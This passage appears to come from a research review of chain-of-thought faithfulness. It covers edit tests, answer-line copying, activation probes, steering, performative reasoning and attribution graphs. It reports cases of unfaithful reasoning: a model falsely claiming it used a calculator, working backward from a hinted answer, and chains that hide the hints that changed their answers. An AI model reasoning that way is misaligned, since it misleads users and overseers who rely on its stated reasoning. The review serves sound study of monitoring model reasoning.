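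The agreement rate is therefore a poor way to rank models by faithfulness, because a more accurate model will almost automatically look less faithful. Low agreement isn't good evidence that a model relies on its chain either, since the 23% for Pythia 70M is about what two unrelated guesses would give.

Other conclusions from 2023 still hold. The increase with size in Llama 2 remained after the correction, and capable models often reach the same answer without a chain of thought. Bentham and colleagues didn't run the truncation or mistake tests, and they had no access to the original models, so they couldn't check whether the small ones also favoured certain letters.

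Human judgements link faithfulness to accuracy in the opposite direction. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed about 1,300 chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. About 69% of the unfaithful ones led to wrong answers. Answer correctness alone identified unfaithful chains at least as well as any of the automatic metrics, and only a language model prompted to judge the chains did better.

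One of those metrics removes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. It should score a chain that annotators labelled faithful above one they labelled unfaithful, but it did so only about 35% of the time. Accuracy doesn't fully explain this reversal, because the figure was 33% among correct answers alone. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas an answer that came from a rationalisation may depend on the rationalisation's exact text. The labels are people's judgements and could be wrong, but the metric doesn't measure what the annotators meant by faithfulness.

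### The final answer line

A large gap between accuracy with and without the chain doesn't show that the model followed the reasoning, because it may have copied the answer from the last line.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 3B worked solutions from GSM8K and corrupted one third of each solution at a time by changing its numbers and operations. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy by 0.76, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy. Most of that drop came from the final answer line. After Garcia removed the line, corrupting the last third cut accuracy by only 0.04, slightly less than the 0.06 for the middle third.

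A second experiment varied the reasoning steps and the answer line separately. The table gives accuracy.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Corrupting the steps had little effect when the answer line was correct, but when it was wrong, correct steps raised the 3B model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. So the model could make some use of the steps, though this did not show when the answer line was correct.

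An answer line can therefore mislead an experimenter. If the edit changes the line, accuracy collapses and the whole chain looks essential, although the model may have used only the last sentence. The chain looks ignored when the edit leaves the line alone, because the answer stays the same, but the model may have needed every step to write that line. When Qwen 2.5 3B wrote its own chains, fewer than 4% of the answers it eventually got right were available after the first step. Yet when Garcia put a wrong answer line on chains the model had written, the model followed that line 69% of the time.

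Larger models usually followed a wrong line less often when the steps above it were correct.

| Model | Followed the wrong line | Accuracy from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 48% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1% | 30% |

The 32B model could answer some of the questions directly, but that can't explain its 94% accuracy when its chain of thought contained a wrong line. It must usually have worked from the correct steps.

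These rates also depend on the wording of the line and on the scoring. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a plainly worded wrong line 59% of the time. With more forceful wording, it followed the line every time if answers with a stray minus sign count and 30% of the time if they don't, and its accuracy was zero either way. The last three rows of the table used the plainer wording and the others used the more forceful one, so the table exaggerates the effect of size. But the rate also falls with size within the Qwen 2.5 family when the wording is the same, from 59% at 7B to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B.

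The copying also depends on where the wrong answer appears. When Garcia moved it from the end of the chain to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5 7B followed it only 2% of the time. Instruction training doesn't seem to be the main cause of the copying, because the base version of the same model followed the wrong line 90% of the time.

Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. When Garcia replaced it with a remark about verifying the computation, the 7B model put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral replacement prevented most of the minus signs, but accuracy on intact chains still fell from 61% to 27%.

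The evidence comes mainly from solutions with a fixed closing phrase and from models with up to 32 billion parameters. Garcia presents this evidence as a problem for the 2023 tests, but it doesn't apply to the mistake test, in which the model wrote a new ending. The problem is more serious for tests that keep the original ending, such as the one in which Resck and colleagues introduced one-word mistakes.

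### Explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful

None of these controls shows whether a metric can recognise a faithful explanation, because that requires knowing why the model gave its answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) changes the facts a model works from so that the reason is known. If one version of a model has Berlin as the capital of France and another has London, both should answer No when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. "Berlin is the capital of France" is then a faithful explanation for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

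A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Choosing at random would give 0.5. The table shows results for the four edit tests from 2023, with Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it.

| Test | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
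| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

The filler-token test did best of all on facts with Qwen but was wrong 72% of the time on the same task with Gemma. Truncation had a similar reversal. Paraphrase was the most consistent, significantly beating chance in five of the eight cells, though never by much. No test significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions, which are the closest of the four tasks to ordinary chains of thought.

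These figures are based on changes in probability. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the filler-token test's score on facts with Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.008. Yes/no scores tie whenever both explanations pass or both fail, and a tie counts as a failure. The low score therefore shows that counting changed answers can rarely distinguish the two explanations, not that the test chose the wrong one 99% of the time.

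The known cases have weaknesses too. The researchers mostly changed facts by stating new ones in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. For analogies it did so less than half the time, so many of those edits may not have worked, and the analogy scores are hard to interpret. The fact-checking edits nearly always passed this check, so the disagreement between Qwen and Gemma on fact-checking is the most convincing evidence against the metrics.

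### Chains that do not mention a hint

In their December 2025 paper on hints, Zaman and Srivastava used disagreement between metrics to defend chains of thought. One metric counts a chain as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. By that metric, at least 80% of the chains from three small models were unfaithful, whatever the task or kind of hint. They then applied two other tests to those chains.

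The filler-token test left the hint in the prompt. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in Llama 3.2 3B it changed for 60% when black squares marked the suggested option. The highest figure in two larger models was 72%. When the hint revealed the answer in the question's metadata, the larger models' answers almost never changed, except those of Qwen-3-32B on one dataset.

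In the unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues, half or more of the eligible chains from Llama 3.2 3B had at least one influential step. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, with relatively high filler-token scores and low unlearning scores. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single metric captures faithfulness.

The two tests had little chance of confirming each other. A chain passes the filler-token test only if removing it changes the answer, and the unlearning test can't cover most of the chains that pass.

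To support their view that such chains are merely incomplete, the researchers sampled up to 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint from a Stanford professor, this probability reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would get about the same result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Someone who read a single chain would usually find no mention of the hint.

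Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were merely random, drawing more samples should also make them more common for the other kinds of hint, and in the small models it barely did. This isn't decisive, because a hint mentioned in one chain in a thousand would still appear in fewer than 2% of sets of 16 chains.

The chains moved to questions without the hint are stronger evidence, because they still influenced the answer. Hints in metadata that stated the answer mostly acted directly, while the subtler black-square hints mostly acted through the chain.

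The language model that checked whether chains mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected 31% of the real ones. The researchers therefore repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on chains that contained no hint-related words, and reached the same conclusions.

A chain that passes these tests may still explain the answer poorly. If a hint causes a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and that argument causes it to choose B, a reader of the chain would not learn why the argument was one-sided. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and they recommend using several tests together.

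### A checklist for reading an edit study

In a hypothetical study, researchers give a 7-billion-parameter model 100 math problems, corrupt the middle third of each finished chain of thought, and then force the model to answer. They report that 90 answers stayed the same. Five further measurements would help explain that result.

1. **Answers from the question alone.** If the model gives only 10 of its original answers without a chain, knowing the answer in advance can explain few of the 90. If it gives 85, the result says very little about the chain. The rest of the prompt should stay the same in both conditions. Cox and colleagues note that when they replaced chains with an ellipsis, the worked examples in the prompt still contained reasoning, while those in their no-chain baseline did not. This probably made the ellipsis condition easier.

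2. **The same edit without the answer line.** Suppose that once the line is gone, the intact chains still lead to 88 of the original answers but the corrupted ones lead to only 45. The middle third then matters for about 43 problems, and the answer line was hiding most of that. The intact chains are an essential comparison, because removing the line can lower accuracy by itself.

3. **Edits at every position.** In Garcia's synthetic problems, the first third of the chain defined the quantities and the last third didn't restate the answer. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by 77 points, and corrupting the last third had no significant effect. On GSM8K, where the solutions end with the answer, only the last third mattered. A study that edits just the middle would miss both effects.

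4. **Probabilities as well as answers.** If the average probability of the 45 surviving answers falls from 0.98 to 0.75, the corrupted steps affected many of those too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores edits by the drop in the original answer's probability. Resck and colleagues prefer the drop in log-probability, because a raw drop can't be larger than the starting probability. Their measures broadly agreed with a count of changed answers, but in Qwen a difference between knowledge and reasoning tasks disappeared when they used only the count.

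5. **Resumed reasoning, reported separately.** Suppose the model continues from the corrupted third instead of answering at once, and gets back to 85 of its original answers. The new text may show whether it corrected the error or simply passed over it. The edit should also be one the model could plausibly have written itself, because Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored or quickly wrote over sentences that didn't fit the surrounding text.

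In this example, about half of the 90 unchanged answers depended on the answer line. A study that used only resumed reasoning would have reported a similar number of unchanged answers, 85. In that study the model would have had no answer line to copy, so error recovery would be the more likely explanation.

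## Reading and steering the answer inside the model

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by its text or by the probabilities it gave to its answers. With an open model, researchers can also record activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes, and look for the answer there before the model has written it.

### Activations, probes and steering

In a forward pass, every layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each list has 2,560 numbers. Each layer adds its results to the list from the layer below, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A single number in it rarely means anything by itself, but a direction in the space that all the numbers define may correspond to a piece of information, such as whether a statement is plausible.

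A probe is a small classifier trained to read such information. Cox and colleagues built a very simple one for two-option questions. They recorded the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", which was the last token before the chain of thought. They then averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

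A new activation gets a high score if it points in nearly the same direction as w.

They measured the probe's success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no". Suppose two "yes" questions score 0.4 and 0.1, and two "no" questions score 0.2 and −0.3. The "yes" question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

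A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does by adding the direction w, scaled by α, to the activations while the model writes. If the answer changes, the direction has some influence on it.

### Answers that probes can read before the chain

Cox and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, both released in 2024. For each task, they used 500 questions to build the probe and another 500 to test it. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is the average.

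| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained from the chain | Answers flipped by removing the chain | Answers flipped by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | +9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

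The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 pairings of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out those answers during the chain. But the results for individual models fit this less well. Gemma 2 9B had the highest AUC of any model on logical deduction, even though reasoning raised its accuracy there by 24 points. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC and gained nothing from reasoning. It was right only 62% of the time with or without a chain, and the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness. A probe can't reliably predict an answer that depends partly on chance, so a low AUC doesn't always mean that the chain determined the answer.

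The two edits used 50 correct answers for each pairing. Removing the chain flipped more than 20% of them in only two cases, both on sports (52% for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B). GPT-5 made the misleading chains by changing as few words as possible in the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. It left out any statement of that answer, so the models can't have flipped by copying it.

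On anachronisms, the probes predicted the model's upcoming answer almost perfectly, yet misleading chains changed more than half of every model's answers. A model can therefore form an answer early and still change it when the chain contradicts it. On questions about acceptable behaviour, the probes were just as accurate, but misleading chains changed far fewer answers. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how often a misleading chain will change a model's answers.

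Removing the chain may not show whether the answer was formed before it, although Cox and colleagues call this the direct test. In the logic results, probes found the least evidence of an answer formed before the chain, but removing the chain changed at most 20% of answers. The models may have worked out the unchanged answers from the question in the last forward pass, so the effect of removing the chain is weak evidence of when they would have settled on an answer with the chain in place.

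Probes can also partly predict how a model will respond to an edit. Jia and Mu altered steps in the solutions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes after it finishes thinking. A probe predicted with 74.6% accuracy whether the model would bypass the altered step, and with 89.4% accuracy whether it would carry the error through to a wrong answer. The second figure is less impressive if few errors carry through, because a probe that always predicted "no" would also be right most of the time.

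### Steering a model towards the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues then took questions the models had answered correctly and steered the models along w towards the other answer at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task. The random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the disruption left the model guessing between two options. They had less effect on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the effect of steering along w was clearer.

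The steered chains often went wrong in one of two ways. In what the paper calls confabulation, the model invented a premise to support the new answer. Asked about a sentence in which Lionel Messi shoots a free throw, one model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In non-entailment, the premises were correct but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

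In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a language model classed 108 as both confabulation and non-entailment, meaning they had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. It classed 47 as confabulation alone and 40 as non-entailment alone, and mistakenly classed the other five as sound. Cox and colleagues argue that the steered model's reasoning is intact when it confabulates, since it has to choose false premises that support the false answer. That seems right for the Messi example, but the responses with both faults, over half of the sample, look more like general breakdown, which became more common as the steering got stronger.

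It is also unclear whether the steering changed the answer directly or through the chain of thought. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards yes or no, as they acknowledge. The limes response fits that explanation. In the Messi response, the steering changed the chain, and the false premise may then have produced the answer. Stopping the steering before the final answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

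Cox and colleagues tried steering one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, and it had little effect. The AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering barely flipped more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that more of a reasoning model's answer is determined in the chain of thought itself. Their method may also work badly on this model, so the result doesn't show how often the answers of larger, newer models are determined beforehand.

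### Probes compared with a reader of the text

*Reasoning Theater* studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. It tracked the final answer through each chain using a probe, forced answers, and a separate language model that read the chain so far. The separate model named the option the reasoning model seemed to have chosen, or replied that the choice was unclear.

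The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder part of GPQA. A probe on a single token did little better than chance, because most tokens in a long chain carry no clear sign of the answer. The researchers used an attention probe instead, which learns to combine the activations of all the tokens up to a given point.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader could identify the answer. The paper calls reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its activations already reveal a confident answer. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to R1's eventual answer before the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

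The researchers measured this gap by plotting each method's accuracy against progress through the chain, smoothing the curves and comparing their slopes. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a whole chain while the reader's rises from 43% to 95%, the average slopes are 0.10 and 0.52, so the gap is 0.42. A large gap means that the activations already contained information that appears only later in the text.

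| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Because the measure compares slopes, a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would score 0. R1's score on GPQA-Diamond was low mainly because all three methods began near chance and improved together, not because the probe held a constant lead. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker in gpt-oss-120b.

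The researchers didn't edit the chain, so these results are about what a reader can learn from it. They also found that R1 could usually have stopped early. When they ended each chain once the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens.

Smaller versions of R1, whose answers are harder to predict at the start of the chain, also had a narrower gap between probe and reader in its first half. The paper attributes this to their weaker priors. But the reader caught up with the probe fastest in the full-size R1. The full model and its distilled versions also differ in training, so size may not be the only cause.

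The results from the distilled models also show a weakness in forced answers. As these models' chains went on, the probes became more accurate but the forced answers did not. The paper attributes this to the forcing prompt being text the model would not have written itself. If so, forced answers can make a model look undecided when its activations already indicate a likely answer.

### Backtracking and changes of belief

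R1 showed fewer signs of changing its mind in chains where the probe was confident throughout, although a model that had settled on an answer and was only acting out its reasoning might be expected to act out doubts as well. The researchers had a language model mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains where the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end, and 4.5% in the others.

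*Reasoning Theater* concludes that such steps reflect real uncertainty. For example, one R1 chain responded to a question about what a print statement outputs in Python 3, and the probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that would be correct in Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the chain, and both R1's text and the probe's reading changed. A confident early reading can therefore fail to predict the final answer.

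The overall evidence is weaker than that example. The confident chains still contained doubts at nearly half the rate of the others, and a hard question could make a model both less confident and more likely to backtrack, even if the two didn't happen at the same point in the chain. The researchers checked whether doubts came within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's reading. In R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, the order tended to reverse in gpt-oss-120b, and the results depended on the window size. A chain with many doubts is more likely to come from an uncertain model, but a particular "wait" may not mark a change in the model's internal answer.

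### The next word or the final answer

A probe in the middle of a chain of thought may be detecting the next word rather than the final answer. When a model is about to write a candidate's name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. If that candidate is also the final answer, the probe could score well by detecting only the name.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the candidate a model was about to name from its final answer. At the token just before the model named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another of the same design to predict the final answer. The model had not yet named the final answer in the first two rows of the table, but sometimes had in the third. Chance levels are in parentheses.

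| Model and task | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic puzzles | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic puzzles | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen's puzzle solutions, the probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens afterwards it fell to 0.389.

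The low figures for the final answer could mean that the probe was too weak to find it. To check, the researchers added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations. On the puzzles, the probe could detect this signal at a tenth of its full strength, and its accuracy on Qwen rose from 0.221 to 0.317. The probe was therefore not completely insensitive, but it could still miss the model's own answer if the model encodes it differently from the added signal.

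They also edited the model's activations directly by swapping them. Just before Qwen named one candidate, they replaced an activation with one recorded just before it named another. Qwen then wrote the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random point in the chain. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, perhaps because the model could recover in the rest of its reasoning. This test was exploratory, and the researchers' attempt at ordinary steering failed its own check, changing none of 400 answers.

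Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on MMLU, in a test whose rules Han and colleagues had fixed in advance. They applied an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* at points where the model would soon mention a letter other than its final answer. At the main layer, the probe's accuracy was 0.628 above its baseline for the final answer, but only 0.230 above for the letter the model would soon mention. The probe could detect the final answer even before the model had mentioned any letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than simply the correct answer.

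The two settings differ in model, task, probe and position in the text, and Han and colleagues couldn't identify which difference reversed the result. An attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes didn't train properly. The difference in model is probably not the main cause, since Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer in an exploratory run on MMLU. The difference in task seems a more likely cause. A model can recall many MMLU answers immediately, whereas a probe found no trace of the puzzle answers before Qwen began to reason.

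This confound is a smaller problem for Cox and colleagues' probes, which read the model's activations at the colon before the chain, where no answer is about to appear. It is also unlikely to explain the early readings on MMLU, where the final answer was easier to read. But for probes placed mid-chain on problems that need reasoning, a good score is not enough to show that the model has decided on an answer.

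### An early answer to the car-wash question

Some early readings reveal an answer that the model later drops. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a question from someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking and then justified it, and Jo tested whether Qwen3-8B did the same.

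The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and gave no recommendation in 6. Long reasoning barely helped. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model still gave the wrong answer in 85 to 100% of sampled runs, depending on the instructions. Long reasoning had seemed to help in a first attempt with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but many of those chains were cut off before they reached an answer. One chain discussed walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash.

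Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. The results depended heavily on the wording of the question. Even with activations from the recommendation itself, asking "What answer is this model going to give?" worked in 2 of 16 cases, while offering the choice of walk or drive worked in 11.

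The oracle read "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that went on to recommend walking, and in 5 of the 6 that recommended driving, so it didn't predict which answer the model would give. It also wasn't just reading the next word, since it read "walk" in runs where the model then recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. The readings fit this, but they could also reflect the topic, because a question about a short trip may suggest walking more than an unrelated prompt does. The evidence comes from 22 runs on one question, and it establishes the behaviour much better than its cause.

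### Answers that settle late in addition

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a different pattern in additions of two to six digits. Dalton compared three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on example responses, the second also on pairs of better and worse responses, and the third also with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

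Dalton cut the chains for 77 four- and six-digit problems at natural breaks and forced an answer at each break to see when answers settled. Each of the three stages answered from its own chains and from those of the other two. Among chains that ended correctly, the forced answer was often right before any reasoning, usually wrong through the middle, and right again near the end.

Dalton counted an answer as committed only if it was correct at one break and at every later one. Halfway through the chain, between 0 and 18.8% of answers were committed, depending on which stage wrote the chain, which stage answered and the length of the numbers. The range was 0 to 44.4% at 80% of the way through and 40.0 to 84.4% at the end. Commitment came later than *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found in most reasoning models' chains, but Dalton's definition is stricter and excludes answers that are stable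 but wrong.

The drop in the middle can occur even if the model hasn't lost the answer, because nearby text can dominate forced answers, as it can the probes just before a wrong candidate. For example, a forced answer after "the tens place is 12" may pick up the 12, even if the model could still have added the original numbers.

A wrong chain could also override answers that the model knew. The first stage had written chains ending in wrong answers for ten problems that both it and the last stage could solve directly. When given each chain up to its final answer, the first stage repeated the mistake on all ten problems and the last stage on seven. Dalton leaves open whether the stages calculated from the written steps or extracted a result already stated there.

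Probes could also read whether a column would receive a carried 1. They were right 71 to 74% of the time just before the reasoning began, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer. Two other ways of changing the carry inside the model also failed to control it reliably. Dalton notes that the model may spread this information over several tokens or layers, in which case the interventions would miss it.

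Another of Dalton's experiments left the chain's text unchanged but stopped the model from attending to parts of it. Hiding the line that added a carry was little more disruptive than hiding a random line. But the line before it usually stated the carry too, so Dalton hid both lines. In the last stage of the model, this cut accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair of lines cut it to 78.6%. The first result alone would have suggested that the model barely used the written carry. Hiding both lines also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry may not explain the whole drop.

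### Three computations traced through a model

Probes test for information that the experimenter chose in advance, while an attribution graph is meant to trace the steps that led to a particular word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Each graph shows which features activated which others on the way to the output. Because the graphs describe the substitute, the researchers checked them by suppressing features in the original model.

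They compared three pieces of written reasoning.

In the first case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which matches what it wrote.

In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily do without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the number was apparently a guess. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method could have missed some computation, such as a bias towards the digits that cosines often have.

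In the third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5. This time the prompt said that a person had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new answer. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested.

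An edit test might not distinguish the first case from the third. If an experimenter changed the written result and the model still gave its original answer, the model could have taken the root of 64 again in the first case and copied the 4 from the prompt in the third. Both answers would look independent of the chain, but only the first chain describes how the model got its result.

Lindsey and colleagues present these as examples of what can happen and don't estimate how often it does. Their graphs satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and in these examples they already suspected what they would find. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show the model working backwards from the 4 but not why it attended to the hint.
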